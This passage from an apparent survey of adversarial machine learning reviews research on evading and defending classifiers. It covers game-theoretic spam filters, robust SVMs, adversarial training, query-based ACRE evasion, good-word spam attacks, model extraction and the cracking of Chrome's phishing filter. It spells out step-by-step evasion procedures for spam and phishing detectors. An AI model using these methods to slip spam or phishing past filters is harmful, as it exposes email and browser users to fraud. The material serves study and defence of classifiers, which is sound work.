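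The designer also moves last. The spammer assumes he faces plain naive Bayes, and the designer relies on that assumption. The next table gives the operator's average utility per message in the example when spammers do nothing, when they disguise their mail against naive Bayes, and when they respond to whichever filter is in use. The third filter in the table is a cruder one that blocks every message containing "spyware".

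| | Undisguised spam | Disguised against naive Bayes | Disguised against the filter in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive Bayes** | 0.63 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| **Adjusted filter** | −0.05 | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| **Block all "spyware"** | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The adjusted filter is the best of the three in the one situation it was built for. When the spammer moves again, the filter's utility drops below 0, the utility the operator would get by passing every message.

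Dalvi and colleagues simulated further rounds. In each, the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's verdicts. This model behaved much like the filter, and the spammer used it to disguise his mail. The adjusted filter beat naive Bayes in every round, so the method is less fragile on real mail than in the example. But when the spammer could add words, the filter's utility kept alternating between two values. The innocent-looking words he added in one round became common in spam, so the next model no longer treated them as innocent. He then stopped using them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

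### Minimax over deleted features

A designer who can't predict what an attacker will do can prepare for the worst the attacker could do within some limit. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) does this for an adversary who can delete up to *K* features from each input by setting them to zero. The deletions can also be accidental, as when a camera has dead pixels.

The method builds on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose basic form is linear. With labels *y* = +1 or −1, the margin of an input *x* is *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* is the vector of weights and *b* is a constant. The margin is positive if the classifier is right, and a larger positive margin means the input lies further from the boundary between the classes. SVM training minimises the sum of a penalty on large weights and the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is above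 1.

Each feature contributes *yw*ⱼ*x*ⱼ to the margin, so the most harmful deletion removes the *K* largest contributions. If four features contribute 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3, the margin is 2.4, and deleting the two largest contributions leaves 0.1. If each feature contributed 0.6, the margin would also be 2.4, but deleting two would leave 1.2. Globerson and Roweis add the total of the *K* largest contributions to the loss of each training example, and show that the resulting problem is a quadratic programme, a standard type that software can solve efficiently. The solution spreads the weight over many features, so the classifier doesn't depend on any small group of them.

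They trained on only 50 images of each handwritten digit, chose pairs of digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. Their classifier lost less accuracy than the SVM. On a standard spam collection, it did better than the SVM even with nothing deleted. On mail from one author's inbox, it outperformed the SVM until 20 of the 185 features were missing, and beyond that both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class. But the digit tests deleted pixels at random, so they measure tolerance of broken sensors more than resistance to an attacker. Deletion also covers only some of what spammers do, since they can add features by padding a message as well as delete them by misspelling a word like "spyware".

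Limiting only the number of deletions treats all features as equally easy to attack. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, give each feature a value that reflects its importance and limit the total value that the adversary may remove. Differing values are essential for digit images. When every pixel had the same value, even a low limit let the adversary ruin every classifier they tried, because he could use it all on the informative pixels in the middle of the image. They suggest that a designer could justify giving important features higher values by using more reliable sensors for them.

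Dekel and colleagues' first method uses one constraint for each set of features that the adversary might remove. A filter with 57 features and an adversary who can remove five of them would need more than four million constraints for every training message. They derive a much smaller problem that has exactly the same solution if every value is 0 or 1 and is a bounded approximation otherwise. They also replace the usual SVM penalty with a cap on the largest single weight, which again spreads the weight out. On spam, this did about as well as Teo and colleagues' improved version of Globerson and Roweis's method. It did clearly better on digits, and Dekel and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the classifier can use those that remain.

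They say their adversary is static and doesn't learn over time. A spammer who corrupts one feature after another will eventually force the operator to design new features and retrain. Using a classifier that relies on many features at once only delays this.

### Prediction games

Minimax assumes a zero-sum game, so it is too pessimistic when the opponent's goal is not the opposite of the operator's. In the three-word example, an opponent who cared only about doing harm would delete "spyware" as well, even though he would then have nothing to sell. He could make spam look like any legitimate message, and the operator could do no better than let every message through, for an average utility of 0. A spammer who wants sales keeps the word, and the operator can get 0.58. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) makes the same point about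 fraud. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam without losing legitimate mail.

Their alternative gives each side its own cost function. For a training set of *n* messages, the learner chooses weights *w* and the data generator, who stands for all senders together, moves each *x*ᵢ to *ẋ*ᵢ:

learner's cost = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ ℓ(*w*·*ẋ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + ρ × (penalty on *w*)

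generator's cost = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ′ ℓ′(*w*·*ẋ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + ρ′ × (distance between the old data and the new)

The two sides may have different losses, ℓ and ℓ′, and may give each message different weights, *c*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ′. The constant ρ′ sets the size of the penalty for changing the data.

If both sides move at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one exists if the losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), the penalties are smooth and strongly convex, and each player chooses from a set that is closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if any blend of two permitted choices is also permitted. The three-word example fails this last condition, because a message either contains "meeting" or it doesn't. Without randomisation, the example has no equilibrium. The sender does best to disguise the message against naive Bayes, the filter does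 best to adjust to the disguise, and the sender then does better with the undisguised message again.

The learner needs to know that an equilibrium is unique, because if there are two and each player picks a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) presented a theorem giving conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, which wrongly assumed that a property of two matrices must also hold for their sum. The 2012 paper withdraws the theorem and proves a revised one. Even a unique equilibrium is a safe choice for the learner only if the players know each other's objectives, the opponent acts rationally and neither side sees the other's move first.

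Spammers can often violate that last condition by testing their mail on the filter. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore has the learner commit first and lets the data generator see the weights. Such two-level problems are hard in general, but this one becomes simpler if the price of a change is its squared distance and the generator may move the data freely. Setting the derivative of the generator's cost to zero shows that his best response shifts every instance along the weight vector:

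*ẋ*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + τᵢ*w*

τᵢ depends on how much the opponent gains from a better score, and it shrinks as ρ′, the penalty on changes, rises. The learner can put this formula into its own problem and choose *w* with the response already included. In the three-word example, the filter that blocks every "spyware" message is the best one to commit to without randomizing. It scores less than the adjusted filter does at its best, but the spammer has no reply to it. If the spammer didn't find disguises worthwhile, naive Bayes would score 0.63 per message, so an operator who commits to the cruder filter gives up 0.05 per message in that case to guard against disguises.

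### From prices to norm bounds

A spammer who gains 20 per message and pays 1 per word will never add more than 20 words, so a price implies a limit. Work on deep networks mostly drops the price and keeps the limit. The attacker may replace an image *x* with *x* + δ for any change δ whose size is at most ε, and the designer looks for parameters θ that minimise the expected worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *y*) ]

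The norm used to measure the size ‖δ‖ determines what kind of change the attacker may make. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so limiting it permits small changes to every pixel in an image. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and limiting it favours large changes to a few pixels, which Biggio and Roli compare to a sprinkling of salt and pepper.

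For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. The margin becomes

*y*(*w*·(*x* + δ) + *b*) = *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) + Σⱼ *yw*ⱼδⱼ

He wants each term in the last sum to be as low as possible. Since δⱼ lies between −ε and ε, the lowest value of *yw*ⱼδⱼ is −ε|*w*ⱼ|, which he gets by moving feature *j* by the full ε in the direction that hurts. Adding up the terms gives the worst-case margin:

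*y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) − ε‖*w*‖₁

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Let *w* = (2, −1, 1), *b* = 0 and *y* = +1. The input (1, 1, 0) has a margin of 1, and ‖*w*‖₁ is 4. With ε = 0.2, the worst input is (0.8, 1.2, −0.2), with a margin of 0.2, so the classifier is still right. With ε = 0.25, the margin falls to exactly 0, and the input is on the boundary.

The formula also helps explain why tiny changes can defeat a classifier with many inputs. If an image has 784 pixels and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, then ‖*w*‖₁ is 78.4. Changing every pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for most people to notice, can lower the margin by almost 1.6.

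A different limit on the attacker gives a different penalty on the weights. If the attacker can change the features by at most ε in total, he does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest weight, which reduces the margin by ε times that weight. In the example, changing the first feature by 0.5 removes the whole margin. This explains the cap that Dekel and colleagues put on the largest weight, since their adversary also attacks a few features at a time. Biggio and Roli report the general result, which Xu and colleagues proved for linear SVMs, that training against bounded worst-case noise is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The penalty is measured in the dual of the norm that limits the noise. Choosing a penalty therefore also determines which kind of attack the classifier is trained to resist, even if the designer doesn't intend it.

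In a deep network, the effect of a change depends on the input and on all the other changes, so there is no such formula, and adversarial training approximates the inner maximum instead. For each batch of training examples, a program takes several small steps in the direction that most increases the loss, pulls the result back within the limit after each step, and then updates the network on the altered examples. Unlike in the linear case, the steps may fail to find the worst change, and the network then trains on an easier problem than intended. Pinto and colleagues' training of Walker2D follows the same min–max pattern, with forces in place of altered pixels.

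### What deep-learning research rediscovered

Biggio and Roli argue that researchers on deep networks repeatedly rediscovered what the security field already knew. One of their examples is the substitute attack, in which an attacker who can't see a classifier trains another on similar data, alters inputs to fool it, and then uses those inputs against the original. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2013, and Papernot and colleagues did it for deep networks in 2017. The 2013 work also took repeated gradient steps within a limit, a method that reappeared from 2016. Biggio and Roli also consider adversarial training as a defence not very different from the earlier adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues.

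The dates support them on attacks, although Biggio is defending the priority of his own work. The case is weaker for defences. In a single round, Dalvi and colleagues calculate how the attack changes one probability instead of retraining on altered messages. They can do this because naive Bayes is so simple. Their repeated game comes closer to adversarial training because each new model learns from disguised mail.

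Research on deep networks still produced new findings. Szegedy and colleagues had expected the smallest change that alters a network's label to be visible, such as a different background or a change to the object's shape. They found that it was almost invisible. Nothing in the spam literature had predicted this, since fifty extra words in an email are easy to see. The finding also raised the question of what such networks have learned if their labels are so unstable. Biggio and Roli themselves credit Madry and colleagues, in 2018, with the first adversarial training that held up against many kinds of attack, not only the kind used in training.

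The different starting points also affected how people measure robustness. Researchers who study a network's sensitivity look for the smallest change to an input that alters its label. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker will instead choose the change that makes the classifier most confident in the wrong answer, within whatever limit he faces, and that security tests should use such changes too.

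### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Defences have often looked strong because nobody had yet attacked them properly. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Against a nonlinear SVM, their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. But as Biggio and Roli observe, the strategy suited linear classifiers. An attacker who can follow the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, doesn't need to invert the transformation. Biggio and colleagues published a gradient attack, also in 2013, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

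Distillation, a 2016 defence for deep networks, failed in a similar way. It trains a network so that its output hardly responds to small changes in the input. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail because the gradient is close to zero, but inputs that fool the network may still be nearby. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues got around this by attacking a smoother substitute network and using the resulting inputs against the original. Carlini and Wagner broke distillation the same year by searching for inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence, rather than for the smallest change that causes an error.

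Both defences had passed a fixed test, which the researchers chose without considering how an attacker would respond to that particular defence. An adaptive attack is designed around the defence being tested. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In the three-word example, the adjusted filter scores 0.71 against disguises aimed at naive Bayes but −0.05 against a spammer who responds to the adjustment. The main experiments of Dalvi and colleagues were a fixed test, and their repeated game was an early, partly adaptive one.

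How well a defence works also depends on the strength of the attack. Biggio and Roli describe a test on the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which had to recognise 28 household objects. One version of the classifier rejected any image whose internal representation in the network lay far from those of the training images. This worked against small changes, though it caused some extra errors on normal images. It failed against larger changes, because the representation of an altered detergent bottle became indistinguishable from that of a real cup, even though the picture still looked nothing like a cup. A test using only small changes would have missed this failure, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change. The plot can also change which classifier looks best, since the one that is most accurate on clean data may be the first to fail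 as the changes grow.

Researchers continued to test defences against weak attacks after these failures, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by defeating 13 published defences. For a linear classifier, such tests are unnecessary because the formula for the worst-case margin gives the most damage that any attack within the limit can do. For a deep network, the failure of one attack is little evidence that the next will fail. Biggio and Roli mention formal verification, which tries to prove that no permitted change alters the label, as one way to obtain a guarantee.

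## How an attacker finds cheap evasions by querying a classifier

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer knows the filter's weights. Real spammers usually don't, but many can open an account with the target mail provider, send it test messages, and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek ask how many such tests an attacker needs to disguise a message while changing it little more than he would if he knew the weights. They call this adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE.

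### The ACRE problem

The attacker starts with one instance that the classifier labels positive, *x*⁺, and one that it labels negative, *x*⁻. For a spammer, these could be an old advertisement and any ordinary email from his inbox. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses, and he can submit any combination of feature values as a membership query, which returns only the label. The classifier does not change during the attack.

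He also knows the linear cost *a*(*x*) of sending *x* in place of his ideal instance *x*ᵃ, which is the total price of the changes. The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier *c* is the cost of the cheapest instance that gets through:

MAC(*c*, *a*) = min *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0

A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if some algorithm always finds a minimum-cost negative instance, for every classifier and cost function in the two sets, using only polynomially many queries. The number of queries may grow like a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting instances. With *n* = 100 features, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Because the exact minimum is often too hard to find, Lowd and Meek also define ACRE *k*-learnability, which only requires a negative instance that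 costs at most *k* times the minimum. Both definitions limit the number of queries but not the attacker's computing time.

ACRE resembles two older problems in learning theory. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner receives random examples from a fixed distribution and must, with high probability, produce a classifier that makes few errors on that distribution. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, but usually still wants a classifier that is accurate overall. An ACRE attacker needs only one low-cost instance that evades the classifier, so he does not have to learn most of the boundary between the classes. ACRE also assumes no distribution over instances, and measures the attacker's success only by the cost of the instance he finds.

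The difficulty therefore depends on the cost function as well as the classifier. If all instances have the same cost, *x*⁻ is already optimal and the attacker needs no queries. At the other extreme, suppose a classifier labels only two instances negative, and the attacker knows one but the other has a lower cost. Each failed query rules out only the instance he submitted, so unless he is lucky, he has to try exponentially many. Simple rules are much easier. If a filter blocks exactly the messages that contain "cheap" and "watch" but not "meeting", the attacker can take a blocked message and flip one feature at a time. The label changes only for the three words in the rule, so he needs just one query per feature.

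### Linear classifiers with continuous features

Lowd and Meek show that when a linear classifier's features can take any numerical value, an attacker can find an evasion whose cost is as close to the minimum as he likes. In an invented example, the hidden weights are 2, 1 and −4, and the threshold is 10. The attacker's ideal instance is (6, 3, 1), which scores 11, so it is positive. He also knows that (0, 0, 0) is negative. Changing the three features costs him 1, 1 and 4 per unit, respectively.

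1. He looks for a *sign witness*, a pair of instances that differ in only one feature and have different labels. To find one, he starts from the positive instance and changes its features one by one to the values in the negative instance, with a query after each change. At some point the label has to flip. Here it flips at once, because (0, 3, 1) scores −1. The lower value gave the negative label, so the first weight must be positive.
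2. He finds the boundary along that feature by binary search, halving the interval with each query, and arrives at 5.5. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change any label, so he can call the first weight 1. He then moves one unit below the boundary, to (4.5, 3, 1). In his units, this instance is exactly 1 below the threshold.
3. From there he does a line search on each of the other features, moving it until the label flips. The second feature has to rise by 2, so its weight is 1/2. The third has to fall by 0.5, so its weight is −2. He now has all the true weights, divided by two.
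4. He divides the size of each weight by the cost of changing that feature, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first feature has the best ratio, so he returns to his ideal instance and changes only that feature until the label flips. This happens at 5.5, and the disguise costs 0.5.

The third feature has the largest weight, but changing it would cost twice as much. The attacker also gains nothing by changing several features at once. Each additional unit of cost on a given feature lowers the score by the same amount, so the attacker does best to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

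A line search locates the boundary only approximately, so the attacker's weights are slightly wrong and he may choose a feature slightly worse than the best one. If both the weights and the final search are accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε/4, his cost is at most (1 + ε/4)² times the minimum, which is less than 1 + ε as long as ε is below 8. Extra precision takes few queries, since ten more in a binary search shrink the interval about a thousandfold. He could search forever along a feature with a weight of zero, but he can use the costs to determine when a weight is too small for its feature to have the best ratio, and then treat that weight as zero. Linear classifiers with continuous features are therefore ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear costs.

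### Linear classifiers with Boolean features

Most spam filters record only whether a word is present, so an attacker can add or remove a word but can't change its value gradually. He may not even be able to find out whether a word has any effect. Suppose four words have weights of 3, 5, 8 and 12, the threshold is 11, and a fifth word has a weight of 0.5. The fifth word can change the label only if the weights of the other words present add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. Any other sum is at least 1 away from the threshold, so adding 0.5 makes no difference.

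Finding a sign witness for the fifth word therefore means finding a subset of the other weights with a given sum. This is the subset sum problem, which is easy with four numbers but NP-hard in general. Lowd and Meek use it to prove that deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is NP-complete, which means that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check. Here the check takes two queries. The problem would still be hard if the attacker could read the weights.

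Their way around it is an algorithm that never tries to learn all the weights. It requires every change to cost the same, say 1 per word added or removed. The attacker starts from the negative instance *x*⁻ and lists its changes, meaning the features in which it differs from his ideal message *x*ᵃ. He then tries two kinds of step:

- undo one change, if the message still gets through;
- replace two changes with a single new one, if the message still gets through.

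Each successful step lowers the cost by 1, and he stops when no step of either kind works.

Suppose the score of the attacker's ideal message has to fall by 10, and the available changes lower it by 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3. If his search has reached the message with the changes worth 4, 3 and 3, that message just gets through. Undoing any one of them leaves a reduction of at most 7, and replacing any two with a 5 leaves at most 4 + 5 = 9. The search therefore stops at three changes, although the two changes worth 5 would have been enough.

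The search never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Let *G* be the required reduction, and suppose the best solution has *m* changes but the search has stopped with more than 2*m*. Assume for simplicity that the two solutions share no changes. At least one of the *m* changes in the best solution must be worth *G*/*m* or more. Every change in the attacker's solution is necessary, so if he sets one aside, the rest are worth less than *G* in total. At least 2*m* changes remain, enough for *m* pairs, so the weakest pair must be worth less than *G*/*m*. Replacing that pair with the strong change from the best solution would keep the message negative with one fewer change, so the search can't have stopped. Lowd and Meek extend the argument to solutions that share some changes. Linear classifiers with Boolean features are thus ACRE 2-learnable when all changes cost the same.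 The proof does not cover unequal costs, such as those of a spammer who can easily add a greeting but would lose most of his sales if he removed his product's name.

### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean algorithm on two linear spam filters with almost 290,000 features. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes, which derives its weights from word frequencies. The other was a maximum entropy filter, also called logistic regression, which chooses its weights to predict the labels directly. Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attribute partly to inconsistent labelling.

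The simulated spammer could add or remove only words from a given list. The three lists contained 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training data, and 1,000 words chosen at random. Lowd and Meek also reduced the number of queries the algorithm needed, for example by recording which changes could never help. They ran it 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting from one spam message and one legitimate message.

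| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictionary** | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| **Dictionary** | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| **Common words** | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| **Common words** | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
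| **Random words** | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| **Random words** | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, the median cost was within 17% of the minimum. The worst case was 50% above the minimum, as in the example with 4, 3 and 3. The proof allows up to 100%.

The table leaves out the runs in which the spammer never found a sign witness and so could not begin. These were 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. While looking for the first witness, the spammer could change any word in the body of either message but not the subject line or headers, which sometimes decided the label by themselves. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer would get around this by editing the subject or starting from another pair of messages. This seems likely, but they did not test it.

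The results with shorter word lists show how little the spammer needs to know about the features. With 1,000 random words, he had to change 31 words to get past naive Bayes, compared with 23 when he had the whole dictionary, and he needed less than a tenth of the queries. The assumption that the attacker knows every feature therefore matters less than it seems to, at least for filters that use ordinary words. The assumption that queries take no effort matters more, because sending 23,000 test messages is a lot of work to disguise one advertisement.

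### What queries cost, and what they buy

A spammer needs fewer queries per message if he uses them to build a list of words that will disguise almost any spam. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, measured how well this works on filters trained on the same kind of Hotmail data. The attacker first finds two messages that differ by one word, one that the filter just barely blocks and one that it lets through. He then adds each word in the dictionary, one at a time, to the blocked message. Any word that gets it through is a "good word", one that counts towards legitimate mail. In a more thorough version, he also finds words that count towards spam and compares the good words with them. If a message with a spam word and a good word gets through, the good word outweighs the spam word.

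The next table shows how many words the attacker must add to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many queries he needs to find them.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best list made without queries** | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| **First good words found** | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| **Best good words** | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

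The number of queries worth making depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for a list of words that will get 10 million messages delivered, but say even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The attacker can save time by testing many words in parallel.

Without queries, an attack's success depends heavily on which words the attacker adds. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, perhaps because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped a little, but the attacker would have had to add more than 800 of them. The lists in the first row of the table, which came from comparing public texts, worked without queries. Lowd and Meek ranked words by how much more often they occurred in news articles or online discussions than in a public archive of spam, which is close to how naive Bayes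 calculates weights. Graham-Cumming cites the study as evidence that passive attacks with random or common words don't work against naive Bayes. That is accurate for those two attacks but doesn't apply to the lists made by comparing public texts.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam when nobody was attacking, but it was much easier to defeat with queries. It had more words with very large weights, and a spammer who finds a few of those needs few others. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. Globerson and Roweis later spread the weight over many features for a similar reason.

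An operator could also make the filter give some wrong answers at random to mislead the attacker. Lowd and Meek expect this to help little, because the attacker can repeat each test and take the most common answer, and because the extra errors would also affect the filter's users.

Retraining the filters worked much better. The thorough attack had reduced the amount of spam each filter blocked, by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 messages to the training data, disguising the spam among them in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters recovered to at least 99.8% of their original performance, even against disguised spam. However, the spammer in this test kept using his old word list, and Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight based on performance on the test messages, which favours the retrained filters. The result shows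 that a word list goes out of date once the operator has examples of its use, but not how the filter would do against a spammer who starts querying again. Lowd and Meek only hope that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### Beyond linear classifiers

Many detectors of malicious activity have curved boundaries. An intrusion detector may accept all traffic within a certain distance of the average and flag the rest, so its negative (benign) instances form a ball. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers for which either the positive or the negative instances form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Linear classifiers belong to this family because both of their sets are convex.

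The number of queries needed to learn the boundary of a general convex set can grow exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues show that the attacker can find a cheap evasion without learning the boundary. Suppose that the positive set is convex and the costs are linear, as in ACRE. The instances that cost at most *C* then form a diamond-shaped body around *x*ᵃ. At each corner, the attacker has raised or lowered a single feature as far as *C* allows, so *n* features give 2*n* corners. If the classifier labels all the corners positive, then by convexity everything between them is positive too, and no evasion costs *C* or less. If one corner is negative, the attacker has found an evasion that costs *C*. Either result halves his uncertainty about the minimum cost of evasion, and he can repeat the test with another value of *C*.

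For example, suppose there are 100 features and the attacker knows that the cheapest evasion costs between 1 and 1,000. He needs seven rounds of at most 200 queries each, or at most 1,400 in all, to get within 10% of the minimum. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that needs fewer queries in the worst case, and they prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than one query per feature. For linear classifiers, their improved search takes fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's reconstruction of the weights.

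The method depends on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is ordinary distance (the ℓ₂ norm), the instances that cost at most *C* form a ball, which has no corners. To be sure that the whole ball is positive, the attacker has to surround it with positive instances, and in many dimensions this takes a huge number of them. Nelson and colleagues prove that getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum can require at least

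[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((*n* − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features, this is about 1.3 million for an evasion that costs up to twice the minimum, and more than 10³⁷ for one within 10% of it. Both figures describe the worst classifier in the family and an attacker who insists on a guarantee. Someone who is satisfied with any evasion he can afford may need far fewer queries.

When the negative set is the convex one, as with the intrusion detector, the attacker can use a randomised search that works for both linear costs and ordinary distance. The number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. This counts as efficient in theory, but for 100 features the fifth power is ten billion, and few attackers could send that many test packets unnoticed.

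The results also assume that the attacker can query any point in the feature space, although he can only send real emails or real network traffic. A search may require a combination of feature values that no email has, and even if such an email exists, he has to work out how to write it. Nelson and colleagues describe this as generally difficult, and list noisy answers and partly unknown features as further obstacles. They leave open whether an attacker can succeed against a classifier that learns while he queries it. Their theorems are more useful for identifying which classifiers could be vulnerable, so that a defender knows about them, than for predicting what an attacker will achieve.

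### Copying the classifier

Model extraction means using a model's outputs to build an exact or approximate copy of it. Lowd and Meek's line searches extract a linear classifier by recovering all its weights up to a common factor. An attacker who wants to evade a filter can then use a substitute attack, testing as many disguises as he likes on the copy without sending any to the filter.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn the best classifier of a given type from examples, an attacker who sees enough inputs with that classifier's labels can efficiently learn a copy that almost always agrees with it. The attacker's task is easier because the defender's own classifier is of that type and reproduces the labels perfectly, whereas there may be no classifier of that type that perfectly separates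 spam from legitimate mail. In tests on Enron email, the copies behaved broadly as the theorem predicts, more clearly for support vector machines than for naive Bayes.

Vorobeychik and Li present this as a major generalisation of the work on ACRE, but it solves a different problem. Their attacker's copy is accurate on average over a distribution of ordinary inputs, as in PAC learning. If the classifier labels only two instances negative, as in the earlier example, and both are rare, a copy that labels everything positive is almost always right, but it doesn't lead the attacker to any evasion. More realistic copies may have a milder form of this problem. An attacker looks for evasions where ordinary inputs are scarce, so his copy has had few examples to learn from there.

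A defender can make copying harder by training two classifiers and choosing between them at random for each input. Suppose that they disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs, and that the defender uses the first with probability *p*. The attacker's best copy then errs on a fraction

Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

of inputs. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses them equally often, the copy is wrong 5% of the time. This isn't much of an obstacle. In Vorobeychik and Li's model of a targeted attack, an attacker who has found a way past one of the two classifiers succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 95%. Nor can the defender easily increase Δ, which is at most the sum of the two error rates, so two accurate classifiers have to agree on most inputs. In the Enron tests, randomising between classifiers that used different halves of the features did hinder copying, but the benefit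 faded as the defender's training data grew and the two classifiers became more alike.

The best way to randomise also depends on the attack. Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should use both classifiers equally often against targeted attacks, even if one is less accurate, but should usually use only the more accurate one against indiscriminate attacks. In most of their models, the best value of *p* jumps from one half to zero as one classifier improves, rather than shifting gradually.

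In *'Security Theater'* (2018), Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu tried attacks by someone who knows only the number, type and range of the features and has a limited number of queries. In one version, the attacker trains a copy of the classifier on queries close to the boundary. In the other, he collects instances that the classifier accepts, then alters and blends them to make new ones. On ten datasets, classifiers that had seemed more than 90% accurate let through over 95% of the attacks on average. But these attacks don't take into account how far an instance is from the one the attacker would ideally send, and Lowd and Meek had already pointed out that evasion is trivial if the attacker has no preference among instances. A blend of two legitimate emails will probably pass a spam filter, but it won't advertise the spammer's product. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how little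 someone would have to change a particular advertisement to disguise it. It is more relevant to attackers who need many different inputs that get through and don't care much what they contain.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need queries because he can inspect the classifier itself. Google's Chrome browser, for example, contained a phishing filter that ran on the user's own computer. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues extracted the filter's 2,130 scoring rules and their weights from the running program. Google had disguised the features with a hash function, which turns text such as "PageTerm=password" into a string of digits that can't be directly converted back. But an attacker can hash his own guesses and look for matches. Liang and colleagues did so with lists of web addresses, large collections of text in seven languages, and short letter combinations.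 They recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, which gave them 84.8% of the rules in full.

They then took 100 real phishing pages and got all of them past the filter, either by adding features that counted as legitimate or by removing suspicious ones. When they added structural features, they needed 2.2 per page on average and never more than six. One page imitated the login page of Chase Bank, and the filter gave it a score of 0.9986, where 0.5 or more counts as potential phishing. Adding six terms lowered the score to 0.2784. The attacker can hide such terms from the victim by printing them in the background colour, which takes almost no effort. Liang and colleagues considered whether Google could use longer phrases as features, which would be harder to guess letter by letter. They concluded that this would not be enough, because an attacker could still take phrases from existing web pages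 and hash those.

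## From one decision to many: where an attacker can reach a control policy

A phishing page has to get past Chrome's filter only once. A walking robot makes hundreds of decisions crossing a room, and an attacker who wants it to fall can interfere with any of them. The attacker also has more ways to interfere, because the robot reads sensors, drives motors, moves through surroundings that other people can change, and may still be learning.

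### The loop and its entry points

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide each time step into four moments at which information passes between a policy and its environment. An attacker can tamper with all four:

1. The environment enters a state *s*. The attacker can change the state itself, for example by shoving the robot.
2. The policy receives an observation *o* of that state. The attacker can substitute a false reading.
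3. The policy chooses an action *a* and sends it to the environment. The attacker can substitute another command on its way to the motors.
4. The environment returns a reward *r*. The attacker can substitute another number. The environment then moves to its next state, and the loop starts again.

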